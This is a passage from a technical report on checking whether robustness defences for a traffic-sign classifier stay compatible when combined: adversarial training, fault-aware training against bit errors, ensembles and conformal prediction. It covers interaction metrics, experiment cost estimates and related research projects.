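For three or more defences, Def\Con checks them two at a time. It counts the combination as compatible if no pair conflicts, and as conflicting otherwise. This keeps the number of checks manageable, since the 11 defences that Duddu and colleagues tested form 55 pairs but 165 triples.

The assumption can fail simply because small losses add up. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a loss of up to five points of robust accuracy. Fault-aware training lowers it by three points, and sharing layers between ensemble members lowers it by another three. Each is acceptable when combined with adversarial training alone, but the full combination loses six points and exceeds the limit.

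A problem can also appear only when all the conditions occur together. For example, an attack alone might push the true label from first place to second, and a fault alone might do the same. Testing each separately would give conformal sets of about two labels. But when an attacked image is run on a faulty chip, the true label might drop to sixth, and the conformal set would need six labels to include it.

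One method's side effects can also worsen another's. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews every pair among five goals: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification. Adversarial training tends to widen the differences in accuracy between classes, and conformal sets tend to be larger for groups on which the network is less accurate. Together, these effects could leave the camera with good average results but uselessly large sets for a few rare signs. Cresswell collected only harmful interactions, so his review can't show how common they are, and his five goals don't include tolerance to hardware faults.

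Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that combining several defences can create conflicts that don't occur in any pair. They tested six triples as illustrations, and most of the protections remained effective. On clothing images, for example, a network with adversarial training, explanations and watermarked predictions had 79.37% robust accuracy, compared with 76.59% for adversarial training alone. But every triple included explanations or watermarked predictions, neither of which changes the network, and none combined two defences that act during training. Two triples, one with fine-tuning and the other with pruning, have identical clothing results to the last digit, so one row is probably a copying error. These tests are too easy to support the pairwise assumption for the sign classifier.

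### Measuring an interaction

An experiment can measure how strongly two methods affect each other instead of only deciding whether they conflict. Let m be any score, such as robust accuracy. For methods A and B, the interaction is

$$I = m(AB) - m(A) - m(B) + m(0)$$

where m(0) is the score with neither method. If the two effects simply add up, I is zero.

DieHardNet's accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 provide a real example. If A is fault-aware training and B is the new layer order, with the activation cap in place throughout, the interaction is 5.92 − 9.35 − 7.73 + 10.60 = −0.56. Because this score is a loss, the negative value means the two changes together worked slightly better than their separate effects would predict.

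For the sign classifier, suppose the manufacturer measures these accuracies:

| Test | Neither | Adversarial only | Fault-aware only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, intact weights | 95% | 87% | 94% | 86% | 0 |
| Attacked images, intact weights | 0% | 50% | 3% | 48% | −5 |
| Clean images, 1% bit errors | 65% | 50% | 92% | 84% | +7 |
| Attacked images, 1% bit errors | 0% | 20% | 2% | 45% | +23 |

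Compatibility cannot be judged from the interaction alone. In the second row, the interaction is negative, but the combined network keeps 48 of the 50 points gained from adversarial training, which would be acceptable if a loss of up to 10% of the gain were allowed. In the third row, the interaction is positive because fault-aware training adds 34 points to an adversarially trained network and only 27 to an unprotected one. But the combined network is only 19 points better than the unprotected one, so it loses nearly a third of the 27-point gain from fault-aware training alone, which exceeds the same 10% limit.

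The last row matters most for a car that encounters an altered sign while its memory is faulty. Each method alone helps little in that case, but the combination helps much more. Testing attacks only on intact weights and faults only on clean images would miss this benefit.

With three methods, the manufacturer can calculate the interaction between adversarial and fault-aware training twice, once for single networks and once for ensembles. The difference is the three-way interaction:

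$$m(ABC)-m(AB)-m(AC)-m(BC)+m(A)+m(B)+m(C)-m(0)$$

If the interaction is −5 for single networks and −1 for ensembles, the three-way interaction is +4, which means that using an ensemble reduces the conflict. If the three-way interaction is zero, the two-way results describe the full combination, at least for that score.

### An experiment with eight configurations

Turning each of the three methods on or off gives eight configurations. With ten attack steps and one faulty pass per update, the four single networks (ordinary, adversarial, fault-aware and both) take 1, 11, 2 and 12 passes per batch, or 26 in total. The four corresponding ensembles of five networks take 130. Training all eight configurations once takes as much computation as 156 ordinary training runs, and five repeats take 780. Ensemble members can also serve as the single networks, which reduces the total to 650. This also makes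 the comparison between single networks and ensembles more precise, because the same chance differences in training affect both.

If each run took the 780 minutes that Shafahi and colleagues measured for ordinary CIFAR-10 training, 650 runs would occupy one GPU for almost a year. With the accelerated recipe of Wong and colleagues, which uses a different network, they would take about four days. A research group could clearly do this much computation, even without trying to reduce it.

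The manufacturer can also test the four single-network configurations first and stop there if the results are poor. Five repeats of each take only 130 runs in total and test adversarial training with fault-aware training, the pair whose compatibility is most in doubt. If that pair fails badly, there is little reason to use the other 520 runs to train ensemble members. The manufacturer can add conformal prediction to every configuration without further training.

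Five repeats are enough to detect only fairly large effects. If robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin of error is about 1.9 points for a two-way interaction and 2.6 points for a three-way interaction, assuming independent networks. Duddu and colleagues found a standard deviation for adversarial training of 0.28 points on clothing and 1.30 on faces. Five repeats are far too few for some of their other scores, which varied by more than 30 points between runs.

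Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove compatibility, because a noisy experiment can miss a real one. Szyller and Asokan therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is five points and the combined network scores two points lower. With a standard deviation of one point and five runs of each kind, the 90% interval for the change is about −3.2 to −0.8. This is entirely within the tolerance, so the methods are compatible on that metric. With a standard deviation of five points, the interval is −7.9 to 3.9, which includes losses larger than the tolerance, so the result is inconclusive.

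The tolerance has to be set in advance. In tests of adversarial training with ownership protections, Szyller and Asokan could not establish that clean accuracy stayed within 10 points on FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10. They then found that it stayed within 11 points, and declared no conflict.

All eight configurations should also use the same network, number format and training schedule. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that converting weights from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers can significantly weaken adversarial training. If only the fault-aware networks used 8-bit weights, any resulting loss of robustness would look like an effect of fault-aware training.

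### Testing attacks on many faulty copies

Besides training, each network needs testing under attack with many patterns of bit errors, which takes further computation. An ordinary run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 processes 10 million images. A 50-step attack on the 10,000 test images takes 500,000 attack steps. Each step takes about two thirds of the computation of training on one image once, so the attack takes about 3% of the computation of a training run. Repeating it from scratch on 50 copies of the network with different bit errors takes as much computation as about 1.7 training runs.

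The experiment has 20 ensembles, and attacking an ensemble requires running all five members at every step. Attacking all 20 ensembles, plus one network from each, takes as much computation as 200 ordinary training runs. Using ten random restarts for each attack would raise this to 2,000, about three times the computation used for all the training.

A test that takes much less compute attacks the intact network once and runs the resulting images through the 50 damaged copies. Across the whole experiment, this takes about as much compute as six training runs. The test is appropriate when the attacker doesn't know which bits have failed, but it would overestimate the robustness of a camera whose exact faults the attacker can study.

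A sensible plan is to use the test that needs less compute everywhere and the full attack on 1,000 images. Without restarts, the full attack takes about as much compute as 20 training runs. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but too large to settle a close comparison. The manufacturer should also report results for the worst error patterns, because an average over 50 chips can look good even when five of them are unsafe.

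For each condition, the manufacturer can use the same predictions to calculate the uncertainty scores: coverage, set size, calibration error and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Testing on unfamiliar signs requires a separate test set, and testing resistance to attacks on confidence requires separate attacks. With so many scores, some will cross a threshold by chance, so the manufacturer should choose beforehand the few it will use to judge compatibility.

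### Has anyone measured all three together?

A limited search found no study that combines adversarial training, fault-aware training and uncertainty quantification and reports a score for each. The search may have missed one, especially since researchers who study hardware reliability and those who study adversarial attacks often use different names for similar methods.

GuardAI, a European research project running from October 2024 to September 2027, has similar aims. It develops AI for drones, connected vehicles and 5G networks, where small devices must cope with attacks and uncertain conditions. Savva and colleagues describe a diffusion model that purifies attacked images up to 60 times as fast as the standard version. They report that accuracy under an adaptive attack rose from 55.7% to 74.3%, but other researchers have often found weaker results when they retested purification methods.

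The project has also produced three uncertainty methods. One combines Monte Carlo dropout with conformal prediction. Another adds a second model, trained on increasingly noisy images to learn when to be uncertain. This method accepted about 87% of ordinary inputs but at most 5% of attacked ones. The third compares predictions for several altered versions of the same input and becomes less certain when they differ. Savva and colleagues don't specify whether the attacks also targeted the uncertainty estimates, which would be a harder test.

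GuardAI reports its purification and uncertainty results separately, with none for the two together. It mentions hardware failure as a challenge but does not inject any faults. Its published results therefore cover two of the three problems, and it defends against attacks with purification instead of adversarial training.

Other work from 2026 covers attacks and hardware faults but not uncertainty quantification. RESQ trains networks against both attacks and bit flips but tests them one at a time. Dangarikar and Merkel measured the accuracy of networks that were attacked while some of their weights were stuck at zero. The quickest way to a first test of all three methods together would be to fit conformal thresholds to networks like those in RESQ, which already have both kinds of training. Calibration would take a few thousand forward passes. Experimenters could then attack the networks under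 random bit errors and count how often the prediction sets still contain the true label.
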